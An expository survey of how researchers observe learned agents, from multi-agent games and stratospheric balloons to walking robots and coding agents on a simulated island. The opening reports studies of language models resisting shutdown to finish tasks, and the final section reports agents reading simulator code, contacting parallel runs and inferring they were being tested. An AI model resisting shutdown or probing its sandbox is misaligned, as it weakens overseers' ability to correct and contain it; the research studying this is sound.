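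In 1,000 episodes with the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately with the shutdown in 7%. Warning it in advance that it must allow a shutdown raised this to 84%, and telling it that the shutdown took priority over everything else raised it to 100%. That last revision also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting, so the final 16-point rise may not all come from the statement of priority. A cleaner test kept the original instructions and moved the shutdown to after the task. Compliance was again 100%, which is consistent with the model resisting because its task was unfinished. The researchers don't rule out that the model also has a weaker preference for staying on, which clear instructions override. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also found, in more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models,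 that the behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was.

With full access to a simulator, a researcher can change one moment of one episode, which no set of recordings allows. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this to test explanations of why language-model agents fail at office tasks for a simulated online shop. Another model reads the failed episode and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program restores the exact state before that step, checks that every earlier observation comes out identical, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, it also runs five continuations in which the agent repeats its original action. If four of the five replacement runs succeed and one of the five placebo runs does, the program credits the replacement with raising the success rate by 60 percentage points rather than 80.

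The placebo matters because an agent may recover just because it gets a second chance. Canale and Soulis kept only the 62 failures from which the agent rarely recovered by itself. The best of 13 models proposed replacements that raised success by 51 points on average, but five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Even a successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced action was the original mistake, since changing a later action can sometimes rescue an episode that went wrong much earlier.

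Restoring an earlier state exactly is hard outside environments built for experiments. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services require snapshots and random seeds that can't be reconstructed from a text log. For agents browsing the web, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) argues that clean comparisons are rarely possible because every trial follows its own sequence of pages and decisions. A researcher can still randomly assign a changed prompt or page across many fresh runs, since the runs with and without the change then need to be alike only on average. This can show how the change generally affects the agent's behaviour, but not why a particular run failed.

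## Groups of agents competing and cooperating in shared worlds

In most of the studies so far, one trained agent acted in a world whose other inhabitants followed fixed rules. When several learning agents share a world, each is part of the others' environment. Suppose agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ while the others take actions $a_{-i}$. From its point of view, the chance of ending up in state $s'$ is

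$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\,\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the others. The rules of the world, $P$, stay the same, but if the others learn something new, the same action by agent $i$ starts to have different results.

An agent's behaviour can depend on the other agents around it, which limits what an observer can conclude about any one agent. If a player defends when its partner attacks and attacks when its partner defends, someone who saw it only with attacking partners would call it a defender. A researcher has to watch an agent with many partners and opponents before attributing a habit to the agent itself.

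Sample sizes also become misleading. A hundred two-against-two matches produce 400 player records, but the four players in a match share a map and react to one another, and one side's win is the other's loss. The 400 records may contain little more information than 100 independent ones.

### Capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018; published in *Science* in 2019) studied agents in a version of the video game Quake III Arena in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Two teams each try to carry the other's flag to their own base. A tagged player returns to its own base and drops the flag if it was carrying one. A game lasts five minutes, or 4,500 steps for each agent. The agents see only the pixels of their own first-person view.

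The maps varied so that agents couldn't memorise them. Software generated a new indoor maze for each game and rotated it at random to stop agents from navigating by the sky. Outdoor games used 1,000 hilly landscapes, ten of which the researchers reserved for testing.

Thirty agents trained together, each for about 450,000 games, with teammates and opponents of similar skill from the same population. Each agent had its own reward weights for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. Periodically, the software compared two agents, and if one was doing badly enough, it received a copy of the other's network and reward weights, sometimes with small random changes. The agents are therefore a poor sample of thirty independent individuals, because many may descend from the same few ancestors. A habit they all share could have arisen once and spread by copying.

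In the main test, 40 people with experience of such games played in randomly mixed teams of people and agents. They couldn't talk to each other and didn't know which players were agents. On average, pairs of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and such mixed teams had an estimated 5% chance of winning.

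The researchers rated players with the Elo system from chess, extended to teams. If $B$ and $R$ are the summed ratings of the blue and red players, then

$$P(\text{blue wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(B-R)/400}}.$$

The formula gives a blue team rated 1,300 and 1,100 a 0.76 probability of beating a red team rated 1,200 and 1,000, and gives the same probability to a blue team of two players rated 1,200. Because it adds the players' ratings, it can't represent two good players who get in each other's way, or two mediocre ones who complement each other. This makes it awkward for studying cooperation, although mixing the teams at random stops a player's rating from depending on one regular partner.

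The agents also reacted faster than people, trying to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559. Their aim was better too, with 80% of tags hitting compared with 48%. In a further experiment in *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) tested agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players still won only 21% of games against them. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, but they may have been rating how often they won, since a teammate who captures many flags is pleasant to play with whether or not it coordinates with anyone.

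Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses. On one fixed, complicated map, they studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and talked to each other to coordinate raids that avoided them. After six hours they were winning consistently. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time, even after twelve hours of practice in all. The testers had in effect done fieldwork, and they found regular routes that were hard to see in the tournament because its maps kept changing.

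### Two-second clips

To find recurring behaviours, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 1,000 games for each type of agent and cut them into two-second clips of 30 steps. They described each step with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate and who held each flag. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the clips into 32 groups.

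The algorithm produced only numbered groups, which the researchers interpreted and gave names such as "home base defence", "opponent base camping" (waiting at the opponent's base for the flag to reappear) and "teammate following". Grouping behaviour with an algorithm is faster than writing an ethogram by hand and less likely to favour conspicuous behaviour. But the researchers chose the 56 facts, the length of the clips and the number of groups, and any of these choices can split or merge behaviours. They don't report checking whether independent observers would give the groups the same names.

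The researchers used the frequencies of the 32 groups as a behavioural profile and compared it across training. Camping in the opponent's base appeared early. Following a teammate who was carrying the flag became common midway and then mostly disappeared, while defence of the home base increased towards the end. The human profile was closest to that of agents after 200,000 games, roughly when the agents overtook strong human players. As the agents improved further, their behaviour became less like that of people.

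In *Capture the Flag*, the researchers attribute the decline in following to agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way, but the recordings don't quite establish this. The opponents were always the same scripted bots, so changes in the profile can't be reactions to stronger opponents. But the teammate was always a copy of the agent from the same stage of training. A late agent might follow less because its own policy has changed, or because its teammate now gives it less occasion to follow. Pairing mid-training agents with late ones would separate these explanations.

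In a more direct test of cooperation, pairs of agents fetched flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents. The standard agents, whose networks work on a fast and a slow timescale, averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 23 for agents without the slow part. The researchers credit a coordination strategy, but better navigation alone could also raise the total. Testing each kind of agent on its own would show how much of the gap depends on having a partner.

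### Game facts in the network

Jaderberg and colleagues also tried to read facts about the game from the agents' network activity. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five moments, ranging from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 facts. For each fact, they trained a linear decoder on 4.5 million game situations and tested it on episodes not used in its training.

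They scored each decoder by how often it gave a higher output to a random moment when the fact was true than to a random moment when it was false. Guessing scores 50%. For the fact that both flags are lying away from their bases, the decoder scored 91% with the main agent and 70% with a simpler agent trained against itself. Facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later by facts about tagging and the teammate.

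The researchers call a readable fact "knowledge", but, as with position in the foragers, the information could be present without affecting what the agent does. They also found single neurons that tracked particular facts, including one that was active when the teammate held the flag. They required such neurons to be more than 97% accurate, but high accuracy, like high raw agreement between observers, is easy to reach for rare events. Silencing the teammate neuron during play could have shown whether the agent's response to a flag-carrying teammate depends on it.

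### Hide-and-seek as a record of development

Profiles from capture the flag show behaviours becoming more and less common, but not what caused each change. Competition makes it easier to propose a cause, because one side's new strategy gives the other a reason to change. *Emergent Coordination through Competition* (Lever, Merel and colleagues, 2019) had already described simulated football players progressing from random movement to chasing the ball and then to some cooperation. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) recorded a much longer sequence of behaviours in a game of hide-and-seek.

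One to three hiders and one to three seekers play among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Both teams can move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode has 240 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of the steps, and neither team earns reward during this time. After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Neither team is rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

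| Strategy | Appears after about | Measure that tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run, seekers chase | The start | – |
| Hiders build forts from boxes | 25 million episodes | Boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| Seekers climb ramps into the forts | 100 million | Ramp movement after preparation |
| Hiders take the ramps away and lock them | 110 million | Ramps locked during preparation |
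| Seekers climb onto boxes and ride them to the forts | 380 million | Box movement after preparation (a slight rise) |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | Later still | Boxes locked during preparation |

The researchers expected ramp defence to be the last stage, so box riding surprised them. It works because an agent can move itself without touching the ground, and any box it is holding moves with it.

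The dates are approximate. Elsewhere in the article, ramp defence takes 132.3 million episodes with the standard settings. The measures also can't identify the stages unless someone watches the games. The number of locked boxes rises both when hiders learn to build forts and when they learn to stop box riding, and movement counts don't show where an object went. Baker and colleagues therefore used the counts to track, over time, strategies they could recognise by eye.

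All the players in the main experiments shared a single network, which received information about each player's role. By the definition of an individual used for single agents, each game was one individual playing against itself. Giving every agent its own network also produced all six stages but took more experience, so the sequence doesn't depend on sharing. Variety in training does matter, since with no walls and only one player per team, hiders got no further than running away and using boxes as movable shields. These results come from three seeds, so the order of the stages has been shown only for this game and training method.

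The evidence for teamwork is weaker. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, which Baker and colleagues interpret as division of labour. But two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. On average, each hider in these teams locked only 63% and 45% as many boxes as a lone hider, though a limited supply of boxes could explain part of the drop. The recordings are more convincing, because they show hiders often bringing separate boxes to the same building site and one hider passing a box to its teammate.

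### When reward does not show progress

Reward is a poor measure of progress in this game because one team's gain is always the other's loss. If hiders and seekers improve equally, their rewards stay flat, as they would if neither learned anything. A team's reward can also fall while its play improves. Hiders kept losing reward after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all.

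Baker and colleagues therefore trained their hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks. They compared these agents with untrained networks and with agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Task | How hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an unknown order | Slightly better than both |
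| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have gone out of sight | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as untrained networks, but slower to learn |

The last result is striking because these agents had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills are so entangled with the original game that further training can't easily reuse them. Four of the tests reset the network's final layer and measure how quickly the network relearns, rather than what it can already do. For the counting task, the researchers kept the network fixed and trained only a decoder on its memory.

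They also ran the tests on copies saved at each of the six stages. On the lock-and-return task, performance rose at every stage and was 20% better at the last than at the first. Counting got worse after the first stage. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. So a more advanced strategy in hide-and-seek doesn't imply greater general ability.

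A different kind of test would pit saved copies of the agents from different stages of training against each other. If late hiders did better against mid-training seekers than earlier hiders did, that would be direct evidence of progress at the game itself. The matches would also show whether late hiders had forgotten how to deal with older strategies.

### Predators in training and in testing

Olmez, Birks and Heppenstall (2022), in *Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM*, tested the influence of another agent by training some prey with a predator and some without, for a million steps in each case. The prey learned with PPO, while the predator followed fixed rules, wandering at random and chasing any prey in view. Prey earned 1 point for touching a good object, lost 0.2 for touching a bad one, and lost 1 for being caught. The table gives the averages over 50 test runs.

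| | Tested without predator | Tested with predator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without predator | 1,455 good, 491 bad, never caught; score 1,357 | 1,477 good, 505 bad, caught 102 times; score 1,274 |
| Trained with predator | Not run | 779 good, 707 bad, caught 73 times; score 565 |

Both cells in the top row apparently use the same trained network, so comparing them isolates the effect of adding a predator for prey that had never met one. Their foraging hardly changed, but their score fell because the predator kept catching them. The right-hand column compares two training histories under the same test conditions. Prey that had trained with the predator were caught 29% less often but collected 47% fewer good objects.

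Olmez and colleagues conclude that these prey had learned to weigh the risk of capture against the reward from foraging. If so, they weighed it badly, since avoiding 29 captures saved them 29 points but they collected about 700 fewer good objects. Caution also doesn't explain why they touched 40% more bad objects. In another condition, prey that had trained with the predator for only 580,000 steps collected 327 good objects and 320 bad ones, which is roughly what we would expect if they couldn't tell the two kinds apart and both were equally easy to reach. Perhaps the predator made it harder to learn to forage.

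Filling the empty cell would mean testing prey without the predator they had trained with. If they still foraged just as badly, poor learning would be the better explanation. If their foraging recovered, the predator's presence must have been suppressing it. Comparing the top-left cell with the bottom-right one can't settle this, because both the training and the testing conditions differ.

The design also can't separate the effect of the predator from that of the random seed, because each training condition produced only one network. The very large effect sizes in the article are therefore evidence of a difference between two particular networks. Another training run with the predator might have produced better foragers.

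Another weakness of capture counts is that they depend on how often prey meet the predator as well as how well they escape. Prey that trained with the predator for a million steps were caught 73 times, compared with 55 for those that trained for 580,000, and Olmez and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker avoidance. But the prey with more training also collected more than twice as many good objects, so they may have moved around more and met the predator more often. Captures per encounter would be a better measure of escape skill.

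To study individual behaviour, the researchers played back recordings, paused whenever the predator met a prey, and went through the encounter frame by frame. They describe prey hiding behind walls, dodging, and fleeing in opposite directions, which they call cooperative while conceding that it may be coincidence. They give selected examples but no counts. A prey that ends up behind a wall might be hiding, or might have been heading that way already. To test this, researchers could place these prey and prey that had never trained with a predator in the same position, with the predator approaching, and count how often each kind goes behind the wall.

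Comparing behaviour across conditions helps test explanations for it. Olmez and colleagues saw prey moving in circles only when prey trained without a predator were placed with one. They suggest the circling came from how objects moved during training. But the same network apparently also controlled prey in a condition without the predator, so by that explanation the prey should have circled there too. Either the predator's presence triggers the circling, or the observers missed it in the other condition.

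### Larger groups and automatic observers

Recent studies have brought the methods closer to biology. *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (2025) trained groups of simulated fish that sense their surroundings and communicate with electric signals. The researchers checked that the groups reproduced known results from real fish, at least qualitatively, then tried interventions that would be impractical in a tank. They claim only that realistic senses and simple individual rewards are sufficient to produce such group behaviour. This narrow claim is appropriate because real fish might arrive at the same behaviour in another way.

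Group size can affect which behaviours appear. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes worlds with more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network. These agents evolved by reproduction and mutation without any explicit reward, so they aren't strictly reinforcement learning agents. Some behaviours appeared only in large enough worlds and populations, and behaviour was more consistent at larger scales. A researcher who watches a dozen agents and sees no predation therefore can't assume that a larger population would show none.

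*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) points out that having all agents share a network, a common shortcut, restricts individuality. It recommends newer methods in which each agent learns its own model while communicating with the others. Directly rewarding agents for being different would also produce variety, but the article considers that biologically implausible. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) proposes a method for explaining how individual rules add up to group behaviour, and applies it to robots that assemble into shapes and to predators chasing prey.

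Groups of language-model agents produce logs that are too long for people to read in full. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses a model judge, the AI Anthropologist, to label events within a single step, behaviours that span several steps, and broader emergent patterns. The judge labels each agent's log separately, and also the combined logs of each community detected by an algorithm. Every label comes with a description, a reference to the relevant part of the log and a confidence score. The references are the most useful part because they let a person check the label against the log, whereas the judge may be confident and still wrong. Combining the logs also helps to distinguish an agent's habits from its responses to others. An agent's own log includes only the actions of others that it observed, so what looks like a fixed habit there may turn out, in the combined log, to be a response to another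 agent.

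## Learned controllers observed outdoors: balloons and walking robots

Nearly all the agents discussed so far acted inside software, where researchers could log everything and often rerun an episode. Engineers also used simulators to train controllers for stratospheric balloons and robots that walk on mountain paths, but then had to judge them outdoors, where they could not log everything or control and restore the weather and ground.

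### Steering with the wind

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons to provide internet access from the stratosphere, about twice as high as passenger planes fly. A balloon had to stay near the place it served but could not propel itself sideways. It could only rise or sink to find a wind blowing in a useful direction.

The documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, an open-source simulator that grew out of Loon's work, explains that the balloon sinks by pumping air into its envelope, which makes it denser, and rises by releasing air. Releasing air takes almost no energy, but pumping drains a battery that solar panels can recharge only by day. In the simulator, the controller chooses every three minutes whether to rise, sink or stay level. Over two days that makes $3^{960}$ possible sequences, far too many to check one by one.

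The controller's inputs include the balloon's own condition and the estimated wind at a range of altitudes. The balloon can measure the wind only where it is, and forecasts for other altitudes are often wrong. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, describe how the system combines the two sources. For altitude $l$ above or below the balloon, the estimate is

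$$\hat{W}(l) = W_0(l) + \mathcal{G}(l),$$

where $W_0$ is the forecast and $\mathcal{G}$ is a correction based on how wrong the forecast has been along the balloon's path. The correction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that relies most on nearby measurements and becomes less certain further away. If the forecast has been 3 metres per second too low at the balloon's altitude, the method will correct it substantially just above and below, but hardly at all several kilometres up.

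*The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) explains that the observation also includes a measure of this uncertainty. The ForageWorld agents received no such input.

According to Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020), the researchers added random noise to wind data so that the controller would experience a range of possible conditions. It trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours with distributional Q-learning, which estimates the distribution of returns from each action. In flight, a separate safety layer surrounded the network, so the flight paths show their combined behaviour.

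### From Peru to the Pacific

In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon over Peru with an early learned controller and another nearby with StationSeeker, which its engineers had refined over many years. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the learned controller kept its balloon closer to a ground receiver throughout the test. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped build StationSeeker. The result was encouraging, but with only one pair of balloons, the difference could have been luck.

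The larger trial, which Bellemare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020, took place over the equatorial Pacific. Over 39 days, a later version called Perciatelli44 steered balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours, an average of about three balloons in the air at once. Loon chose this location because StationSeeker performed very well there. Candido reports that the learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of the target more of the time and used less power, but he gives no percentages.

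AI Business, citing the *Nature* article, reports that the learned controller spent an average of 55.1% of its time within 50 km and StationSeeker 40.5%, a difference of 3.5 hours a day. It doesn't link these figures to the Pacific flights. They more likely come from the simulator, since StationSeeker would be unlikely to have had a good reputation at the Pacific site if it spent 60% of its time out of range.

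StationSeeker headed straight for the target, often overshot and had to turn back, while Perciatelli44 approached more slowly and drifted within range. Greaves and Castro show a similar contrast in the simulator and attribute it to Perciatelli44 planning ahead, but a controller that manoeuvres less would also overshoot less. These are mostly impressions from watching flight paths, which Altmann would treat as ideas to test. One test would be to count how often each balloon passed the target and reversed, over a random sample of approaches.

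Greaves and Castro also describe agents that descend in the afternoon to store energy. A balloon that sinks while solar power is plentiful can rise at night using almost no power. The battery level, the time of day or the afternoon winds could trigger the descent, and an experimenter could vary each of these separately in a simulator.

### Flying the old controller alongside

Stratospheric winds change over time. If Loon had flown StationSeeker one month and the learned controller the next, favourable winds in the second month could have passed for better steering. A concurrent comparison, with both controllers flying at once, removes much of this problem. Suppose that each balloon's daily time in range has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the two balloons' results have correlation $\rho$ because they share the weather. The variance of the daily difference between them is then

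$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If daily results have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 28 points with no correlation, but only 14 with $\rho = 0.75$. Loon would then need a quarter as many days for the same precision. This assumes that days are independent, which is optimistic because a balloon that drifts far away may stay out of range for days. For the same reason, 3,000 flight hours contain much less information than 3,000 independent trials.

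Nearby balloons still differ in starting position, hardware and battery charge. Once they choose different altitudes they also meet different winds, but that difference results from the controllers' choices and belongs in the comparison. Candido doesn't say how Loon assigned controllers to balloons, only that the Pacific set-up was similar to the one in Peru, which implies that StationSeeker balloons flew there at the same time. Loon ran its navigation software in data centres, so it could probably have swapped controllers between balloons at random times. It could then have compared both controllers on the same balloon, although one would sometimes have taken over after the other had left the balloon in a bad position.

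Even a perfect concurrent comparison covers only the winds that blew during the trial. Pasetsky and colleagues used a simulator, where every controller can face exactly the same winds, to compare Perciatelli44 with a planner. The planner uses a model of the balloon and the wind to work out its route, and replans every 72 minutes. Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the planner stayed within range 39.4% of the time and Perciatelli44 31.8%. In a smaller test, however, Perciatelli44 did better than the planner once forecast errors reached about three times their usual size. Which controller is better therefore depends on how wrong the forecasts are, and a 39-day trial in one place may sample only a small part of the range of those errors.

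Simulator scores also depend heavily on the simulator. Perciatelli44 scored 31.8% in the open simulator, far below the 55.1% in the *Nature* article, perhaps because the open simulator generates different winds from Loon's own simulator. Pasetsky and colleagues didn't fly their planner, so its advantage outdoors is untested.

### A robot on a mountain path

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller is given a speed and direction and sets how the robot's 12 joints move, 50 times a second, so the outdoor tests concern walking rather than route-finding. Its information about the ground comes from the robot's body, including joint positions and how the robot is moving, and from a height map built with laser scanners or depth cameras.

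Training had two stages. A teacher network learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, with perfect information about the terrain and how slippery it was. A student network then learned to imitate the teacher using only the noisy information a real robot would have. The student controlled the robot outdoors, so the robot's habits may come from the teacher's rewards or from the imitation stage.

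When the researchers modelled stairs as a height map, the vertical faces came out slightly sloped. The policy learned to exploit the slope and then did badly on real stairs, so they rebuilt the simulated ones from boxes. For differences between the simulator and the physical world that they couldn't model exactly, they varied the training by changing the robot's mass, making its feet slip, pushing it and corrupting the height map. The map had ordinary noise in 60% of the student's training, large offsets in 30%, and so much noise in the remaining 10% that it was useless.

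ANYmal completed a 2.2 km loop on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, with 120 metres of climbing and slopes of up to 38%. It reached the summit in 31 minutes, faster than the signposted 35, and finished the loop in 78, close to a hiking planner's estimate of 76. It didn't fall, and people helped only by reattaching a shoe and changing batteries. Miki and colleagues also report no falls in forests, snow and towns, or when four ANYmals explored more than 1,700 metres of underground courses in a robotics competition.

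A hike without a fall is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. If falls occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of none in 2.2 km is $e^{-2.2\lambda}$, which drops to 5% when $\lambda$ is 1.36. The hike therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.4 falls per kilometre. The rate also isn't constant, since one wet root may be riskier than a hundred metres of gravel. The lack of falls depends partly on where people sent the robot. Miki and colleagues describe how it might step off an edge, because its sensors can't detect the ground beyond and the controller acts as if the surface continued.

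No second controller walked the Etzel loop, and the human times are a benchmark only for speed, so the hike doesn't show which part of the design made it possible. To investigate this, the researchers ran controlled tests against an earlier controller that had no height map. In ten trials at each height, the new controller reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the old one began to fail at 20 cm. On steps up to 30.5 cm, the new controller failed mostly by sidestepping the obstacle, which would not appear in a count of falls. But the controllers also differed in ways unrelated to vision, since the old one received only a direction and had learned to walk as fast as it could.

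### When the map and the feet disagree

Outdoors, the height map was often wrong. It showed the top of deep snow as the ground, though the robot's legs sank into it, and it showed overhanging branches as tall obstacles. Such errors are hard to study on a mountain because nobody knows exactly where the firm ground is. Miki and colleagues staged similar ones with obstacles whose shape they knew.

The student network combines its two sources in what the researchers call a belief state, $b_t$:

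$$b_t = g(b'_t) + \alpha \odot m_t$$

Here $m_t$ is a list of features from the height map, $b'_t$ is a running summary of both sources, and $g$ is a small network. Each number in $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies one map feature, so values near 0 block the map. A decoder estimates the terrain from $b_t$, and the researchers could compare this estimate with the map and the real obstacle.

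| Test | Height map | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soft foam block | Solid step | The foot sank; the decoded height dropped and stayed low after the foot lifted |
| Clear acrylic block | Flat ground | The robot walked into the block; the decoded height then rose |
| Stairs with the sensors covered | Random noise | The robot hit the first step, then climbed; it landed hard on the way down but kept its balance |
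| Slippery platform | Unstable while the feet slid | The robot stepped faster; the decoded friction was low |

The test with covered sensors gives the cleanest evidence about vision, because the same controller climbed the same stairs with and without vision. The foam test shows that information from contact persists in the network's memory. It doesn't show that the revised terrain estimate caused the change in gait, because the part of the network that chooses actions also receives the body's readings directly. Freezing the belief state just before contact and checking whether the gait still adapts would help to separate the two possible causes. Miki and colleagues describe these four tests without success counts, so it isn't clear how reliably the robot recovers.

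### What the outdoor log leaves out

In simulation, the researchers knew the true terrain, the friction and the forces on each foot. ANYmal had no sensors that measured these directly, so the researchers could tell from a mountain log that a foot had slipped, but not whether it was on wet rock or loose leaves. The balloon data are similarly limited. X's *The Loon Collection* contains sensor and electrical data from nearly 2,100 flights between 2011 and 2021, but the balloons could measure wind only along their own paths, so researchers can only estimate what would have happened at another altitude.

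An outdoor run can't be repeated exactly, but researchers can reuse part of its log. They can feed the recorded sensor readings back into the network, blank out the height map at one moment and see whether the next action changes. This tests what influenced one decision. It can't show whether the robot would have fallen, because a different step would have produced different readings from then on, which the log doesn't contain.

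Outdoor trials also don't cover all conditions equally. The controller made 50 decisions a second, or about 234,000 over the Etzel hike, probably mostly on ground where many gaits would have worked. A researcher interested in high steps gets only as many as the trail contains, and a chosen trail is a poor guide to how often a working robot would meet them. Testing outdoors isn't always ecologically valid either, since a robot that inspects factories may never encounter a tree root.

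### Longer routes, small comparisons

Later robots have covered rough ground faster, and some have done so on two legs. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes one learned controller that handles stairs, gaps and fallen branches, and reaches a peak speed of 6 metres per second when the robot drops from a height. *MARG* (2025) reports a test of a four-legged robot on a hiking route in Hong Kong. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid robot walked 1.3 km through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a reset or a misstep. By the calculation used for the Etzel, this result rules out only rates above about 2.3 missteps per kilometre. *SSR* reports success rates for laboratory obstacles, but only qualitative results for outdoor stress tests, such as grass blocking the robot's view.

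*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) counts a physical trial as a success only if the robot reaches the end and stops stably; a fall is a failure. Its humanoid succeeded in 10 of 10 trials going up stairs, and in 8 of 10 with a variant of the controller. Both controllers had scored 100% in simulation, so the physical trials may have exposed a weakness in the variant that did not appear in simulation. But if the controllers were equally reliable, the two failures would both occur with the variant about 24% of the time.

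*Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) reports two long hikes in the Swiss Alps. On the Zermatt hike, people had to make two major interventions because of construction zones. Reporting interventions is good practice because a cautious operator can prevent every fall by stepping in early. Researchers therefore need to report falls and interventions together, along with the rule for when an operator steps in.

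Comparing controllers from outdoor logs can be misleading when people choose where to use each one. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one learned policy on stairs and another everywhere else. This was sensible, because the first could climb steps of up to 23 cm and the second only 7 cm. But policy and terrain are confounded in the route's log, so a difference in stumbles could come from either.

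Some outdoor studies measure how well a robot does the task it was deployed for. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) draws on five campaigns with ANYmal robots and reports that a robot covered up to one hectare in 20 minutes. That figure is more directly useful to a forester than a success rate on steps, but it reflects the whole robot system, not just the walking controller.

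Loon's method of running the old controller alongside the new one would also work for walking robots. Two similar robots, one with each controller, could cover the same stretches of path on the same day while observers count falls and interventions on each stretch. Their order would have to be random, because the first robot flattens the snow for the second.

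## Coding agents left on a simulated island without a task

Operators gave the walking robots a direction, and engineers trained the foragers, game players and balloon controllers with a reward for doing their jobs. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026) studied what a coding agent does without a task. In each of thirteen runs, they connected an agent to a body on a simulated island and left it there for thirty hours. The agents climbed, stacked blocks, drew pictures on the ground and made up games. The researchers argue that this behaviour has the marks of play and that the agents learned from it. Their evidence for learning is good, because they edited the agents' memories and measured what changed, but their evidence for play is weaker because of what they told the agents and how they counted.

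### The agent and its island

The agent, called Eko, runs on a language model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiment) inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work. The researchers gave this ordinary coding assistant a body, a memory and a program to keep it going.

The simulator describes the island to the agent in text, listing the name, position, size and colour of every object, and provides no images. The agent has six commands: move to a position, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island has platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point, the Spire, is too high to reach with a simple jump. When the rock lands hard enough, up to eight new cubes appear. The researchers left this for the agents to discover.

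The agent's memory is a folder of text files. The agent logs what happened in one file and keeps knowledge and techniques in another. The model's weights never change, so anything the agent carries from one hour to the next has to be in this folder.

The program starts each session with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stops, the program prompts it to continue doing whatever it wants. Every hour, the program clears the conversation and restores the island, so towers disappear and lost objects return. Five minutes before each reset, it prompts the agent to update its files.

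Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly resets because the agents otherwise became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. One of their main conclusions, that Eko "did not simply wait", therefore holds for an agent with a program that restarts it every hour and prompts it to continue whenever it stops. Without the resets, the same model apparently waits a fair amount.

The researchers also had to keep the agents from finding out about the experiment. In early runs, some agents read the simulator's source code or found parallel runs and began interacting with them. Others inferred from the names of nearby folders that they were experimental subjects, and began writing notes about what the experiment was testing. The researchers therefore put each agent in a sandbox with its own file system and no network connection except to the island, much as field biologists use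 hides to avoid disturbing animals.

### Three records of each run

The first record is the state of the world, which the simulator saves in enough detail to replay any moment. The second is the transcript, which contains the model's reasoning, its commands and their results. The third is the folder of files that the agent wrote.

The world states record what physically happened, but an observer can learn only from the agent's text that a ring of twelve cubes was supposed to be a clock. Cloos and colleagues regard the text as an advantage over ordinary ethology, because it lets them study the goals an agent declares as well as its movements. However, the text is itself behaviour, and an agent can describe its own actions wrongly.

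The memory files are also biased because they contain only what the agent chose to record. They resemble the ad libitum notes that Altmann distrusted, except that the subject writes them instead of an observer. The researchers' template gives each logged event a one-line summary and a short paragraph of detail. The files grew steadily. Agents rarely deleted anything, partly because the template forbids deleting log entries, though they could rewrite the knowledge file.

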